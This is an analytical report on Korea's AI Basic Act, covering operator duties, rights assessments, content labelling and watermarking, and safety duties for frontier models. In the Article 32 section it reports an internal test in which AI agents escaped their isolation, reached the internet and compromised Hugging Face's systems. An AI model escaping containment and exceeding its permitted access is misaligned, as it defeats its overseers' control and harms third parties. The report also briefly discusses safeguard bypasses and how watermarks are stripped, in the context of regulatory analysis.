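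B cannot rely on A for human oversight or documentation, because the decree excludes both from the rule. The likely reason is that A can build an emergency stop but cannot put someone at B in charge of using it, and A's documents cannot prove what B's staff did.

An operator can no longer rely on the developer if it makes a major change to the system, because that change makes it a developer as well. A new page layout would not count as a major change. But if B retrained the model to predict the lowest salary each applicant would accept, and used it to set pay offers, the system would have a new purpose. B would then have to produce the developer's documents too, including an overview of training data it may never have seen.

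### The fundamental-rights impact assessment

Under Article 35, a company must "make efforts" to assess how a product or service that uses high-impact AI may affect people's fundamental rights before providing it. The Act does not require the company to complete an assessment, and it sets no standard for the effort. Shin & Kim's summary describes the duty even more loosely, saying that companies "may" conduct an assessment. MSIT says the purpose is to lead companies to find and correct problems themselves. Companies can also choose whether to keep or publish the assessment, whereas the records and notices under Article 34 are mandatory.

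Article 28 of the decree, in the draft text that the Ministry of Science and ICT reproduces in its Guidelines, lists what an assessment should contain:

- the people or groups whom the AI may affect;
- the fundamental rights at stake;
- the social and economic effects on those rights, and their extent;
- how people use the AI;
- the indicators used in the assessment and the way the company calculated the results;
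- measures to prevent or reduce harm and to make good any loss;
- the results, with a plan for any improvements.

B would be mainly responsible for assessing the recruitment site's impact. In a similar example about marking pupils' work, MSIT assigns the assessment to the firm that offers the marking service, not to the school or the company behind the underlying model. B could do the assessment itself or hire someone else. It would describe how the service operates, imagine how it could harm people, and link each scenario to rights under the Korean constitution. It would then rate the size, duration and likelihood of each effect on a four-level scale. MSIT recommends a new assessment if the service's main functions or the people it affects change significantly.

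MSIT has filled in its form for a fictional hiring service that collects applicants' public social media posts as well as their CVs. The ministry rates the possible effects on equality and on the freedom to choose an occupation as high and long-lasting, and their likelihood as medium. It rates the effect on the right to know as slight, because that right does not generally apply to a private company's hiring decisions.

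The example removes sex, region, race, religion and educational background from the scoring criteria. A model can still pick up the same information from other details, such as a gap in employment, and MSIT warns about such indirect discrimination elsewhere in the Guidelines. The example's regular check for results that disadvantage minorities is therefore the more important safeguard. To check for bias against women, B would need to know which applicants are women, even though the model must not use that fact.

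Public procurement gives companies a reason to carry out the assessment, because state bodies must give priority consideration to products and services whose providers have assessed them. A ministry that wants a recruitment system could still choose one without an assessment, but if B had assessed its system, it would have an advantage over a rival that had not. MSIT recommends keeping the results because the ministry may ask to see them.

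Companies can reuse some assessments prepared under European rules or international standards. The Ministry of Science and ICT accepts European fundamental-rights assessments as reference material, along with assessments under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and ISO/IEC 42005, which covers impact assessment. It has put off deciding when these will formally count. Eichen, however, reports that companies may use existing documents to satisfy the requirement. Article 35 requires only an effort to assess impact, so a careful European assessment of the same ranking system would be good evidence that a company had made that effort. General ISO/IEC 42001 paperwork would be weaker evidence unless it covered that system and the people it ranks.

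### What A and B produce, and what an applicant can ask for

By the time the site opens, the two companies should have the following documents. Only the rights assessment rests on a duty of effort.

| Document | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Review of high-impact status | Reasons for its conclusion about the model | Reasons for its conclusion about the service |
| Risk management plan | Risks in data, design and training | Risks in use, updated from incidents and complaints |
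| Explanation documents | Account of the model and its limits; training data overview | Procedure for requests; answers to users |
| User protection documents | Safety tests and defences against attack | Tests on the site; complaint and compensation procedures |
| Oversight documents | Criteria for intervention; instructions for the stop function | Names of those in charge; inspection records |
| Safety and trust document | Its own measures | Its own measures, and those of A on which it relies |
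| Public notice | The four published items | The four published items |
| Rights assessment | Information for B | The assessment itself |

An applicant whom the system ranks 300th can do much less than these documents suggest, because the procedures for explanations and objections are for users, who here are the employers. The applicant can read the public notices and write to the person named there. In MSIT's fictional hiring service, applicants can also request an explanation or a correction, but only because the provider chose to offer this. Article 34 doesn't entitle the applicant to see A's technical files.

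Applicants have more recourse if the site also serves them directly. If B shows them their own match score or uses the model to recommend jobs to them, it is providing them with an AI service. They would then be users of that service and could use its procedures for explanations and objections. It is doubtful whether they could also challenge the ranking that employers see.

The Personal Information Protection Act may help applicants more. It lets people refuse a fully automated decision that significantly affects their rights, or demand an explanation of it. An applicant could invoke it if the ranking eliminated them before anyone read their application. The right would probably not apply if a recruiter reviewed the application and made the decision, so human review, which protects applicants from the model's mistakes, can also take away their clearest right to an explanation.

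Applicants should ask about their scores early, because B may be unable to reconstruct a particular score after hiring ends. In MSIT's example, the provider destroys applicants' data at that point, which protects their privacy. The five-year rule does not solve this problem, because it covers evidence of the measures B took and does not clearly extend to every ranking B produced.

### What compliance costs

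No survey with a stated method appears to have measured how companies carry out these duties or what they spend on them. Most public claims about the duties come from groups that want lighter or clearer rules. CCIA (2025), an American technology trade association, complained in October that the draft decree did not clearly divide duties between developers and companies that build AI into their services. Sejin Kim and Hodan Omaar, of the Washington think tank ITIF, argued in *통합적 접근의 명암* (2025) that rules such as the high-impact designation add more paperwork than accountability and are likely to waste resources.

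Both criticisms came before the Act took effect, so neither draws on experience of complying with it. MSIT has since largely addressed CCIA's criticism by dividing the duties, though only in its non-binding Guidelines. The criticism about paperwork is unresolved. A company could complete every form in the table above while using a ranking model that treats applicants unfairly, and it would have trouble discovering this without test results and complaint records.

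Small firms can save money by assigning oversight to existing staff, reusing internal documents and relying on a developer's measures. The Korea Information Society Development Institute, a government research institute, advises companies on impact assessments and plans to provide sample reports.

The diabetes study gives a rough idea of what a thorough assessment involves, although it was a research project, not a compliance exercise. Beuthan and colleagues combined a review of the tool's trustworthiness with a trial of the Council of Europe's method for assessing effects on human rights. The paper has 16 authors, and the team included specialists in medicine, computer science, law, ethics and human rights. MSIT does not expect start-ups to assemble such a group for one product, and few could.

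## What must people be told, and how must AI-generated content be marked?

Any company that offers the public a chatbot or an image generator has duties under Article 31, even if it avoids the high-impact duties by staying out of the listed fields. Companies ask about these duties more than any others. Digital Today reports that 51 per cent of questions to MSIT's support desk in its first ten weeks concerned labelling. By late September 2026, transparency accounted for 212 of the desk's 461 online enquiries (46 per cent), according to 조.

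### Three duties in one article

Article 31 covers three things: the service, its output, and output that people could mistake for reality.

| Duty | When it applies | What the user must learn | Permitted form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | The product or service uses generative or high-impact AI | The service runs on such AI | Terms of service, contract, on-screen text, or a sign at the premises |
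| Output label | Generative AI produced the output | AI generated this output | A label people can see or hear, or a machine-readable label plus a notice |
| Deepfake notice | An AI system produced sound, images or video that are hard to distinguish from reality | An AI system generated it | A notice or label that users can clearly recognise |

Lawyers use "deepfake" as shorthand for a category in the Act that is wider than the everyday word. Text cannot qualify, but other content need not depict a real person or be intended to deceive, so a photorealistic picture of a street that does not exist could qualify.

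A sentence in the terms of service can satisfy the advance notice requirement but not the output label requirement, because it doesn't identify a particular picture or answer as AI-generated. For the online shop with the delivery chatbot, one line at the top of the chat window can probably meet both requirements. MSIT can fine a company for omitting the advance notice, but it would first issue a corrective order for a missing label, as Shin & Kim explain.

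### Who has to tell whom?

MSIT's Guidelines place all three duties on the business that ultimately provides the AI product or service to users, according to the lawyer 이근우 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] 우리 회사는 AI를 '쓰는' 쪽 or '제공하는' 쪽*. Eichen reads them the same way.

Shin & Kim's *The AI Basic Act and the Content Industry* (2026) illustrates the rule's reach with a company that develops software to make actors look younger, a second company that sells it as a service to film producers, a studio that uses the service, and a streaming platform that shows the film. The firm lists both the developer and the service company as bound by Article 31. But it also says the duties fall on whoever delivers AI to end users, which would mean the developer has no duties if it supplies only the service company. The studio has no duties because it is a user, and neither the platform nor the viewers have any.

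The service company must therefore inform the studio, which already knows because it ordered the effect, but nobody has to inform the audience. 이근우 defends this result by comparing the studio to a bakery, which sells bread, not ovens. The argument seems fair for a fantasy film but is less convincing for a documentary with synthetic footage, whose viewers have a stronger interest in knowing.

Companies are less sure who must label content when the supply chain is longer. *AI기본법 '표시의무', 현장은 무엇을 고민하는가* (정주연, 2026), an issue paper for the start-up support organisation Startup Alliance, reports that private firms whose AI reaches citizens through a local authority do not know whether they or the authority should apply the label. Global services also do not know whether they must identify their Korean users, perhaps by IP address, and label content only for them.

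### Exemptions and lighter notices

The Enforcement Decree lifts all or part of the notice and labelling duties when the use of AI is already obvious from the product's name, the on-screen text, the outside of the device or the output itself, or when the operator uses the AI only for its own internal work. MSIT can add exemptions by issuing a notice.

정주연, who writes in a personal capacity, reports that companies struggle to find examples of what counts as an obvious use of AI. A chatbot with "AI" in its name seems like a good example. Most companies will add a label even in such cases, because an unnecessary label does them very little harm and wrongly leaving one out breaks the law.

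이근우 points out that the exemption for internal work can leave affected persons without notice, such as applicants whom a company screens with software it bought.

Artistic and creative works also need the deepfake notice, but the operator can give it in a way that does not spoil the work. A realistic synthetic video normally needs an indication throughout playback, such as a logo in the corner. For a creative work, the operator can instead convey the notice by non-visible means or show it at a different time from the main content, which would seem to allow a line in the closing credits. Asia Business Daily's *When and How Should AI-Generated Content Be Labeled* describes clear labelling of deepfakes as mandatory "without exception", which is right about the duty but leaves out this flexibility.

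### Choosing a label

If no exemption applies, the operator has to work out whether the output will leave its service. Output that stays inside can carry its label on the screen around it. The Guidelines, as Shin & Kim summarise them, give examples for several kinds of service:

- A chatbot can show a notice at the start or keep a logo in the chat window.
- A voice assistant can announce itself in speech or on-screen text before use, and need not repeat this at every request. A talking appliance can carry the information on its casing.
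- A game can mark AI characters by their names or opening lines, and tell players at login that it uses AI voices.
- A tool for drafting documents can show a logo and a notice before use, without labelling each draft.

If users can download or share the output, the output itself must carry a label, even if the screen has already shown one. If anyone could mistake the output for reality, people must be able to see or hear that label. Otherwise, the operator can choose between a label of that kind and a machine-readable one.

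| Exported output | Label for people | Machine-readable label |
|---|---|---|
| Text file | Note in the header | File metadata |
| Computer code | Project description or comments in the code | None specified |
| Image | Logo in the picture | Invisible watermark or metadata |
| Video | Logo, or a notice at the start; for deepfakes, an indication throughout | Invisible watermark or metadata; not for deepfakes |
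| Audio | Short announcement at the start | Audio watermark or metadata; not for deepfakes |
| Slides | Note on part of the first slide | Metadata, such as the author field |

A company that chooses a machine-readable label must also tell the user at least once, in words or speech, that AI generated the output. Under the Guidelines, it does so when the user downloads the file. Without this notice, a company could comply without informing anyone, because people do not normally inspect a file's metadata and cannot see an invisible watermark. The machine-readable label allows software to identify the file as AI-generated later, when the notice no longer accompanies it.

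Under the decree, metadata can serve as the label for ordinary output, provided the company also gives a notice. Critics object that this extra notice makes invisible watermarks hardly worth using, 조 reports, but an app with a screen needs only one line of text beside the download button. 정주연 also sees a legal risk because companies are unsure whether metadata alone is enough, though the decree resolves most of that uncertainty.

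The Guidelines' rule on deepfakes is harder to reconcile with the decree. The decree requires operators to use a notice or label that users can easily check by sight, by hearing or *with software*. On its own, the last option might allow a mark that users read with a viewing tool, but the Guidelines exclude machine-readable labels for deepfakes. A cautious company would follow the Guidelines, but one that relied on the decree could argue in court that its wording allows such a mark.

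The decree also requires operators to take account of their main users' age, physical abilities and social circumstances when they label deepfakes. For example, a small grey logo might be enough for an app aimed at designers but not for one aimed at people in their eighties.

The line between output inside a service and output outside it is hard to draw for game screenshots and recorded clips that include AI-made scenery. 문 (2026), in *"AI로 만든 게임 스샷도 워터마크 표시하나요?"*, reports that the lawyer Jeong Ho-seon, speaking at a seminar in Seoul in August, said labelling every such file would be nearly impossible and would go beyond the law's purpose. Jeong advises game companies to put a general notice on the loading screen or in the terms, and to keep internal logs of their use of AI.

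That advice is practical but does not fit the Guidelines easily. A built-in screenshot button exports output, and under the Guidelines a notice inside the service cannot replace a label on exported output. Jeong's position is stronger where the AI made a few trees in the background than where a player can ask it for a realistic scene and save the result. If the studio used AI only as a development tool to draw the trees, Jeong thinks the studio may be a user and not have to label them.

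These answers may change. MSIT revised the transparency Guidelines on 27 January 2026, five days after the Act took effect, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guideline on Artificial Intelligence Transparency Obligations*. The ministry has promised to refine them during the grace period.

### Signed metadata

C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, is a standard for attaching a signed record of origin to a file. The software that makes an image records facts about it, such as which tool made it and whether AI was involved. It then computes a hash of the image, a short string of characters that changes if the image data change, and signs the record and the hash with a secret key.

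Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, recompute the hash and compare it with the one in the record. A program that edits the image can add a new signed record that refers to the old one, so the file can carry a history of its changes.

A valid signature shows who vouches for the record and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the record was true when it was signed. The record is stored alongside the picture in the file, so a program that copies only the picture loses the record. An image without a record could be an ordinary photograph or an AI image that has lost its label.

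정주연 worries that if the state required C2PA, the cost of adopting it would fall hardest on start-ups, and would prefer the law to accept many kinds of mark. 방 (2026) reports in *마크애니, AI 기본법 대응 돕는다…'C2PA 패키지' 지속 지원* that the Korean security company MarkAny offers a C2PA package to small firms and start-ups that need to comply with the Act.

### Invisible watermarks

An invisible watermark is part of the picture itself. In a simple version, software uses a secret key to generate a pattern of plus ones and minus ones, one for each pixel, and adds it to the pixels' brightness values. These values run from 0 to 255, so a change of 1 is too small to notice.

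A detector finds the mark by multiplying each pixel's difference from the average brightness by the matching number in the pattern, then averaging the results. The average is near zero for an unmarked picture, because the positive and negative products nearly cancel out, and near one for a marked picture, because the added pattern is multiplied by itself, which adds one at every pixel.

This is more reliable with more pixels. Suppose brightness typically varies by 40 steps. Over a million pixels, the average for an unmarked picture differs from zero by about 40/√1,000,000, or 0.04, so the mark is 25 times larger than the noise. In a crop that keeps a quarter of the picture, the noise doubles to 0.08 and the mark is still more than 12 times larger, but the detector must work out which part of the pattern the crop contains.

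Compression can remove an invisible watermark because it saves space by discarding detail that people are unlikely to notice, and the watermark consists of such detail. Developers therefore train neural networks to place marks that survive simulated compression, cropping and resizing. Audio watermarks are also hard to notice, because developers place the pattern where louder sounds cover it.

### Statistical watermarks in text

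A text watermark changes how the model chooses words. A language model writes by repeatedly picking the next word, or part of a word, from several plausible candidates. In one well-known scheme, software uses a secret key and the preceding words to split the vocabulary into two random halves, and the model slightly favours one half. A detector with the key reconstructs the halves and counts the favoured words.

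In 200 words of unmarked text, about 100 should come from the favoured halves, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7. If a watermarked text contains 140, that is more than five standard deviations above the expected count, which almost never happens by chance.

Short texts are much harder to identify. With the same preference, a 50-word text would contain 35 favoured words, compared with the 25 expected by chance. Roughly one unmarked text in 300 would contain at least that many, which is far too many for a platform that checks millions of posts. Later editing also weakens the signal, and the method works poorly on computer code because the model has fewer choices when writing it.

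On 5 October 2026 OpenAI announced a text watermark, TextGrain, after Anthropic took a similar step. *오픈AI, 앤트로픽 이어 AI 생성 텍스트에 워터마크…EU 먼저* (박, 2026) reports that TextGrain adds faint statistical signals as the model chooses words, and that OpenAI is introducing it in the European Union first because of the transparency rules there. OpenAI has less reason to hurry in Korea, where the law requires only a notice in the chat window for text that stays in the chat.

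### Fingerprints and detectors

The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, lists digital fingerprints alongside watermarks and secure metadata. A service that uses fingerprints stores a compact description of each output its model produces and later compares suspect files with the collection. This works even if a file has lost all its marks, but only if the file came from a service that keeps such a collection. A fingerprint does not label the file, so it could not satisfy Article 31 by itself.

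Detectors that look for general signs of AI need no cooperation from the company that made the content. Developers train them on examples of human and AI work, and they return an estimate instead of recognising a known mark. Even a fairly accurate detector can mislead when AI content is rare. If 500 of 10,000 pictures come from AI, a detector that catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest will flag 450 AI pictures and 475 genuine ones, so more than half of its flags will be wrong.

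### What survives copying and re-uploading

정주연 argues that marks often disappear once content leaves the service. Text loses its label when someone pastes it into another site. Images and videos can lose theirs through screen capture, cropping, editing or re-uploading.

The argument is plausible but comes without measurements, and MSIT does not appear to have published any for the labels that Korean services use. Still, how each mark works suggests its weaknesses. An ordinary upload can strip metadata without anyone intending it. A visible logo survives an upload but can be cropped out. An invisible watermark may survive both, but it helps only people with the right detector. Someone determined to remove a mark can often succeed, so labels are better at preventing honest mistakes than at stopping fraud.

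The Guidelines' rule on exported text covers files, such as a downloaded report. It does little to ensure that text copied from a chat window is marked, and people probably share a lot of AI text that way.

### A photo app's portraits

A start-up in Seoul offers a photo app that runs on another company's image model. A user uploads a portrait taken in a kitchen and asks for one version with brighter colours, one as a cartoon, and one on a beach in Hawaii.

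The start-up is an AI-using operator. It can give the advance notice on the opening screen and put a label beside the results while the user views them in the app. When the user saves the pictures, each one needs separate treatment.

The cartoon looks like a drawing, so the start-up can choose between a visible logo and a machine-readable label. If it embeds C2PA metadata, it must also display a line saying that AI made the picture when the user downloads it. The beach portrait looks real, so it needs a logo or other visible label in the picture. The start-up might claim that the portrait is a creative work and place the label less prominently, but the line between a creative portrait and a realistic fake is unclear.

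The brighter version is the hardest to classify. It is generative AI output if the image model redraws the whole face to improve the lighting, but not if the app adjusts the colours with an ordinary formula. The present rules do not expressly exempt minor edits.

The user then crops the beach portrait to a square, which removes the logo, and posts it on a social network. Friends conclude that the user has been to Hawaii. The start-up has done what the Guidelines require, and users have no duties under the Act. Shin & Kim find no legal basis for penalising anyone other than an AI business operator for removing a mark during distribution. The friends are not the app's users, so nobody had to notify them.

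### Should the developer or the operator mark content?

A bill that Ahn Cheol-soo of the People Power Party introduced on 26 July 2026 would split the labelling duty between AI developers and the operators that build services on their models. As Ahn describes it, developers would have to apply machine-readable marks, and operators would have to apply marks that users can recognise. The start-up could then no longer choose a hidden label for the cartoon. Its app would have to show a visible one, and the model company would embed the hidden mark.

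An anonymous legal expert quoted by 조 thinks it is more efficient to put the duty on developers, because they have the technical means to apply invisible watermarks. This argument is strongest for text, where the watermark has to be added while the model generates the words, so an operator that receives finished text from someone else's model cannot add one. The argument is weaker for images, since an app can add a watermark or metadata to a picture it has received.

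A developer's mark would also have to survive whatever the operator does next. If the photo app resizes the portrait and saves it in a new format, it might destroy the model company's metadata before the user sees the picture. The bill would work better if it required operators not to damage marks they receive. With open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, whoever runs the model may be able to switch off a mark that its developer intended.

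정주연 fears that future rules will raise costs across the industry by requiring both visible and technical marks. Ahn's bill would require both but divide the work between two companies. A start-up that builds on a large company's model would need only the visible mark, which 정주연 considers easier for small firms.

### When is AI just an editing tool?

Another bill, which Kim Woo-young of the Democratic Party and 16 other lawmakers proposed on 8 July, would exempt generative AI from labelling if it either only assists with standard editing or does not substantially change the user's data or its meaning. The wording closely resembles an exemption in Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission says has applied since 2 August 2026.

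The exemption would settle the case of the brighter portrait, but the beach background is harder. *"생성형AI 표시 의무 일부 완화"...김우영 의원, AI기본법 개정안 발의* (박수형, 2026) lists background generation, along with colour correction, among the simple editing aids that prompted the bill. Yet a new background can change what a picture means, as it did for the friends who believed the trip to Hawaii was real. Because meeting either condition is enough, a company could argue that replacing a background is standard editing and so exempt even when it changes the meaning. If the exemption also applied to realistic images, it would remove the label where it is most useful. Requiring both conditions would avoid this.

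Kim's bill would also replace "artistic or creative" works with "cultural products", a term from Korea's law on promoting cultural industries. Operators could label these products no more intrusively than necessary. Film and game companies would gain certainty, but the start-up would probably find it harder to claim the lighter rule for a private portrait, which is not obviously a product of any industry.

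정주연 wants to go further and tie the strength of a label to the risk of harm. Deepfakes of real people, false information about elections or finance, and content made for fraud would need prominent labels. Lighter rules or exemptions would apply to translation, summaries, camera filters, marketing text for small shops, and services for vulnerable people. Much of this software only converts content from one form to another, such as by reading a book aloud for a blind person. Discussions of international standards tend to limit generative AI to systems that create new content. 정주연 also warns that people who see labels everywhere may stop noticing them, including on deepfakes.

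The warning is reasonable, but it comes without evidence that Korean users have reached that point. The proposal is less persuasive where 정주연 would also apply lighter rules to AI calls that check on people who need care. Someone who lives alone and answers such a call may well believe that the caller is human, and a short announcement would be almost no burden on the service.

### The missing duty on platforms

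Neither bill, as reported, would require a social network to keep the labels on content that users upload. Park Ji-yeon, who heads the technology and media group at Bae, Kim & Lee, raised this gap at a seminar on 16 November. *AI 생성물 표시, 유통 플랫폼 책임은 공백* (홍, 2026) reports Park's argument that the company that applies a label is often not the one able to preserve it, so the law should state clearly what each must do. Park would put the platforms' duty in a separate law instead of the AI Basic Act.

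A separate law makes sense because a platform can distribute a video without providing AI. It would also address a gap that better labels alone cannot fix, since the present rules do not cover the friends of the photo app's user. A platform would inform those friends if it preserved C2PA records and displayed them beside each post. Shin & Kim mention a narrower bill that would amend the law on information networks to impose labelling duties on those who publish advertisements.

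Ahn's bill was still pending in the National Assembly on 16 November, according to 이근우. Kim's bill was also at an early stage in August and does not appear to have advanced since. MSIT is preparing its own changes. A study group it set up in March has met 49 times. 이나연 (2026) reports in *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수* that a linked working group began turning the study group's ideas into draft articles in September. The ministry plans to present the results at a public hearing in December 2026. According to 홍, the changes mainly aim to revise the categories of people and companies that the Act binds.

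## What does the Act require of the most capable models?

Article 32 of the Act covers AI that could cause large-scale harm in any field. The list of high-impact uses might not cover a general-purpose model that helps criminals break into a power grid, because its developer does not supply energy. Article 32 therefore applies based on the AI's scale. It requires the company to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and to submit the results to MSIT.

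Park traces the article to the declarations governments made at the AI summits at Bletchley Park in 2023 and Seoul in 2024, and partly to SB 1047, a California bill that the state's governor vetoed. Korean officials called the article a world first, according to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026). It was first only among countries, because the law on frontier AI (the most capable models) that California passed after the veto took effect three weeks before Korea's.

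### Three criteria

Article 24 of the Enforcement Decree sets three criteria, and a system must meet all of them:

- the computing used to train it totals at least 10^26 floating-point operations;
- it uses state-of-the-art AI technology;
- its risks could have wide and serious effects on life, physical safety or fundamental rights.

A floating-point operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. The threshold is a total number of operations, as Lee correctly states. Eichen gives it as operations per second, which would make it a measure of speed. If an advanced chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second during training, 10,000 chips would reach the threshold of 10^26 operations in about 290 days. Performing that many operations in one second would take 250 billion such chips.

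The other two criteria require judgment. The technology criterion depends on the state of the art, which changes, so a model could drop out of the category when rivals overtake it, even if millions of people still use it and it has become no safer.

### Estimating the compute

The usual estimate for a language model is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training data. For each token, the computer performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

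For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the sum is:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

That is 36 per cent of the Korean threshold but well above the European Union's threshold of 10^25. Ten thousand of the chips described earlier would need about 104 days to do that much computation.

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these the formula takes only the active ones. SK Telecom's A.X K1, which the company described in a technical report in January 2026, has 519 billion parameters but uses about 33 billion at a time. SK Telecom trained it on roughly 10 trillion tokens:

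6 × (3.3 × 10^10) × (1 × 10^13) ≈ 2 × 10^24

So one of Korea's largest models reached about 2 per cent of the threshold. Counting all 519 billion parameters in the calculation would wrongly give 31 per cent. SK Telecom would have had to train the same model on about 50 times as much text to reach the threshold of 10^26.

The formula is one of three methods in the draft Guidelines of September 2025, as summarised in Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*. A company could also use a statistical estimate or its hardware logs, which record how many chips ran and for how long. The logs are probably the most reliable because they include work that the formula misses, such as later rounds of training.

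The notice on safety duties that the Ministry of Science and ICT drafted in July 2026 counts all computing related to training, including data preparation and fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data. A company may leave out computing that made no real contribution to the AI's performance. The draft does not define a real contribution, so two companies with the same computing logs could report different totals.

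### Which models qualify?

Jie reports that in January 2026 the government believed no model in Korea or abroad met the criteria. This was clearly right for Korean models, and Park also found none that reached the compute threshold.

The government's view was already debatable for American models. Park cites projections by the research group Epoch AI of 5 × 10^26 operations for xAI's Grok 4 and 3.8 × 10^26 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, but warns that such figures are speculative. Both models existed when the government gave its view. Officials may have doubted the estimates or thought the models failed one of the other criteria.

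Events since then have made the January view much harder to defend. According to Perez, the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic on 12 June to suspend foreign nationals' access to its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models from all users until it had trained a filter against a known way around its safeguards. It had given Mythos 5 only to selected defenders of computer systems because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic disputed the order and said that nobody had shown any harm, but the third criterion requires only that wide and serious effects be possible.

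The current flagship models of the leading American companies are therefore the most likely to meet all three criteria. This is an inference, because companies rarely publish their training compute, and outsiders can't determine whether a model meets the first criterion without it. MSIT, however, could ask the companies for their hardware logs.

### Managing the risks

The duties fall on the developer that trained the AI. Suppose a developer's red team, people who deliberately try to make a model misbehave, finds that the developer's covered model can write working attacks on the control software of water plants.

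The developer must first record the risks. Eichen's account of the rules lists systemic risks, errors, bias, security weaknesses and misuse as things to look for, and research, past incidents and red-team tests as evidence. The developer must then assess how severe, likely, frequent and manageable each risk is, document the assessment and update it every quarter.

The assessors must come from several disciplines and be independent of the development, business and marketing teams. This requires independence within the company rather than an outside audit. A separate team can resist a product manager's pressure to launch, but it still works for the same chief executive.

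Next, the developer ranks the risk against others and chooses a remedy. It might add a guardrail that blocks requests about industrial control systems, or give the full model only to vetted customers. More serious risks need approval at a higher level. The assessors then repeat the assessment to see whether the remedy worked. For the water-plant attacks, the red team would try to get around the guardrail.

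Article 32 does not require MSIT's approval before release. The developer has three months to file its results after determining that the AI meets the criteria, so a model could be on sale for weeks before MSIT receives anything. MSIT would learn about the water-plant risk earlier only if the developer chose to tell it or an incident occurred.

This fits the government's wider position. *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지”* (박, 2026) reports that the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, rejected calls in September to slow AI development. Bae argued that a country trying to catch up is in a different position from a leading one, and should accelerate while fitting working brakes.

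### Incidents and deadlines

A developer must also set criteria for what counts as a safety incident, watch for incidents and early warning signs, and train staff to respond. It needs a dedicated response team that is independent of its business interests. Eichen's examples of incidents include illegal outputs, leaks of personal data, major malfunctions and loss of control.

The Act requires the monitoring system and the submission of results, but it sets none of the deadlines below. Article 32(3) leaves the methods and the details of submission to a ministerial notice.

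| What the developer files | Deadline | Source of the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Results of its safety measures | Three months after determining that the AI meets the criteria | Guidelines; draft notice of 2025 |
| Updated results | One month after a change raises the risk or a new risk appears | Guidelines; draft notice of 2025 |
| First report of an incident | 24 hours after learning of it | Guidelines; draft notice of 2026 |
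| Report on the initial response | Seven days after the first report | Guidelines; draft notice of 2026 |
| Report on the outcome | 15 days after the first report | Guidelines; draft notice of 2026 |

The deadlines evidently come from the Guidelines, though Eichen does not separate the Guidelines from the decree. Baker Botts found the three-month and one-month deadlines in the draft notice of September 2025, not in the decree. That draft required annual submissions and gave companies seven days to report a serious incident. In comments to the ministry on 24 August 2026, the Business Software Alliance treated the 24-hour, seven-day and 15-day reports as a new duty that the July draft would create.

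MSIT had not adopted the notice by late October. Until it does, a developer that reports an incident on the third day departs from the Guidelines but does not clearly break the law.

Under the July draft, a developer that learns of an incident at 10 a.m. on 1 June must report it by 10 a.m. on 2 June. If it reports on 2 June, its account of the initial response is due by 9 June and its final report by 17 June. The final report must give the cause, the extent of the harm, the steps taken to remove any remaining risk and a plan to prevent a repeat.

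The Business Software Alliance thinks 15 days is too short for this and would replace the fixed deadline with "as soon as practicable". It also points out that California generally allows 15 days for the first report and requires one within 24 hours only when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Alliance's members include OpenAI and Microsoft, which might have to file these reports. Still, finding out why a large model misbehaved can take longer than two weeks. Requiring an interim report on day 15 and a final one later would address the objection while keeping a fixed deadline.

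The alliance's question about when the 24 hours should start is harder to answer. The draft says only that they start when a company becomes aware of an incident, but a company may suspect an incident on Monday, have good reason on Wednesday to believe it happened, and confirm it on Friday. The alliance wants the 24 hours to start at confirmation, which would give companies a reason to investigate slowly.

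An incident in July 2026 shows why it matters when the 24-hour period starts. During an internal OpenAI test, about 1,200 agents, AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves, found a way to communicate although they were meant to be isolated from one another. They reached the open internet, and 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez recounts that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing its source and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Under a rule like Korea's, the 24 hours would probably have started only then. The Act itself probably would not have applied, because it covers conduct abroad only when that conduct affects Korea, and OpenAI was testing agents it had not offered to anyone there.

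The draft defines an incident broadly, as any case in which an AI failure actually harms life, physical safety or fundamental rights. The Korean constitution protects rights as varied as reputation, property and the choice of an occupation, so a chatbot that falsely accuses a real person of a crime might qualify. The Business Software Alliance fears that companies will report so many trivial incidents that serious ones are overlooked, or will look for fewer risks so that they have fewer to report. It wants to limit incidents to grave harms such as death, serious injury or major damage to property. That definition is clearer, but it would leave out a large leak of private conversations. It might also leave out a loss of control that the company contained just in time, and regulators learn a lot from such near misses.

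### Who answers for a modified model?

As with high-impact AI, a company that substantially changes someone else's AI can take over the developer's duties. Eichen's examples here include fine-tuning that changes the model's risks, changing its architecture, and retraining at least a third of its parameters (the text says "retaining", evidently a typo).

The July draft goes further, because a change can push a model over the threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9.5 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold, and another company fine-tunes it with a further 6 × 10^24, bringing the total to 1.01 × 10^26. If the change is substantial and the result meets the other two criteria, the second company owes all the duties in Article 32 and the original developer owes none, although the second company did only about 6 per cent of the computing.

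The Business Software Alliance objects that a company that fine-tunes a model cannot assess risks from training data it has never seen. The alliance would make that company responsible only for the risks its own changes create. The objection is sound, but this remedy would leave nobody to assess the risks already in the original model. A better rule would also require the original developer to hand over its test results and a description of its training data.

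The alliance also wants the ministry to state that Article 32 applies to models and not to the systems built on them. Compute is a property of the model, but risk also depends on the system, as Anthropic's two releases show. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were the same model, with the same training compute. The public version had filters that diverted questions on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, while the restricted version had some of its safeguards lifted. If the duties applied only to the model, a developer might assess it once and give too little attention to the removal of a filter.

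### Is compute a good trigger?

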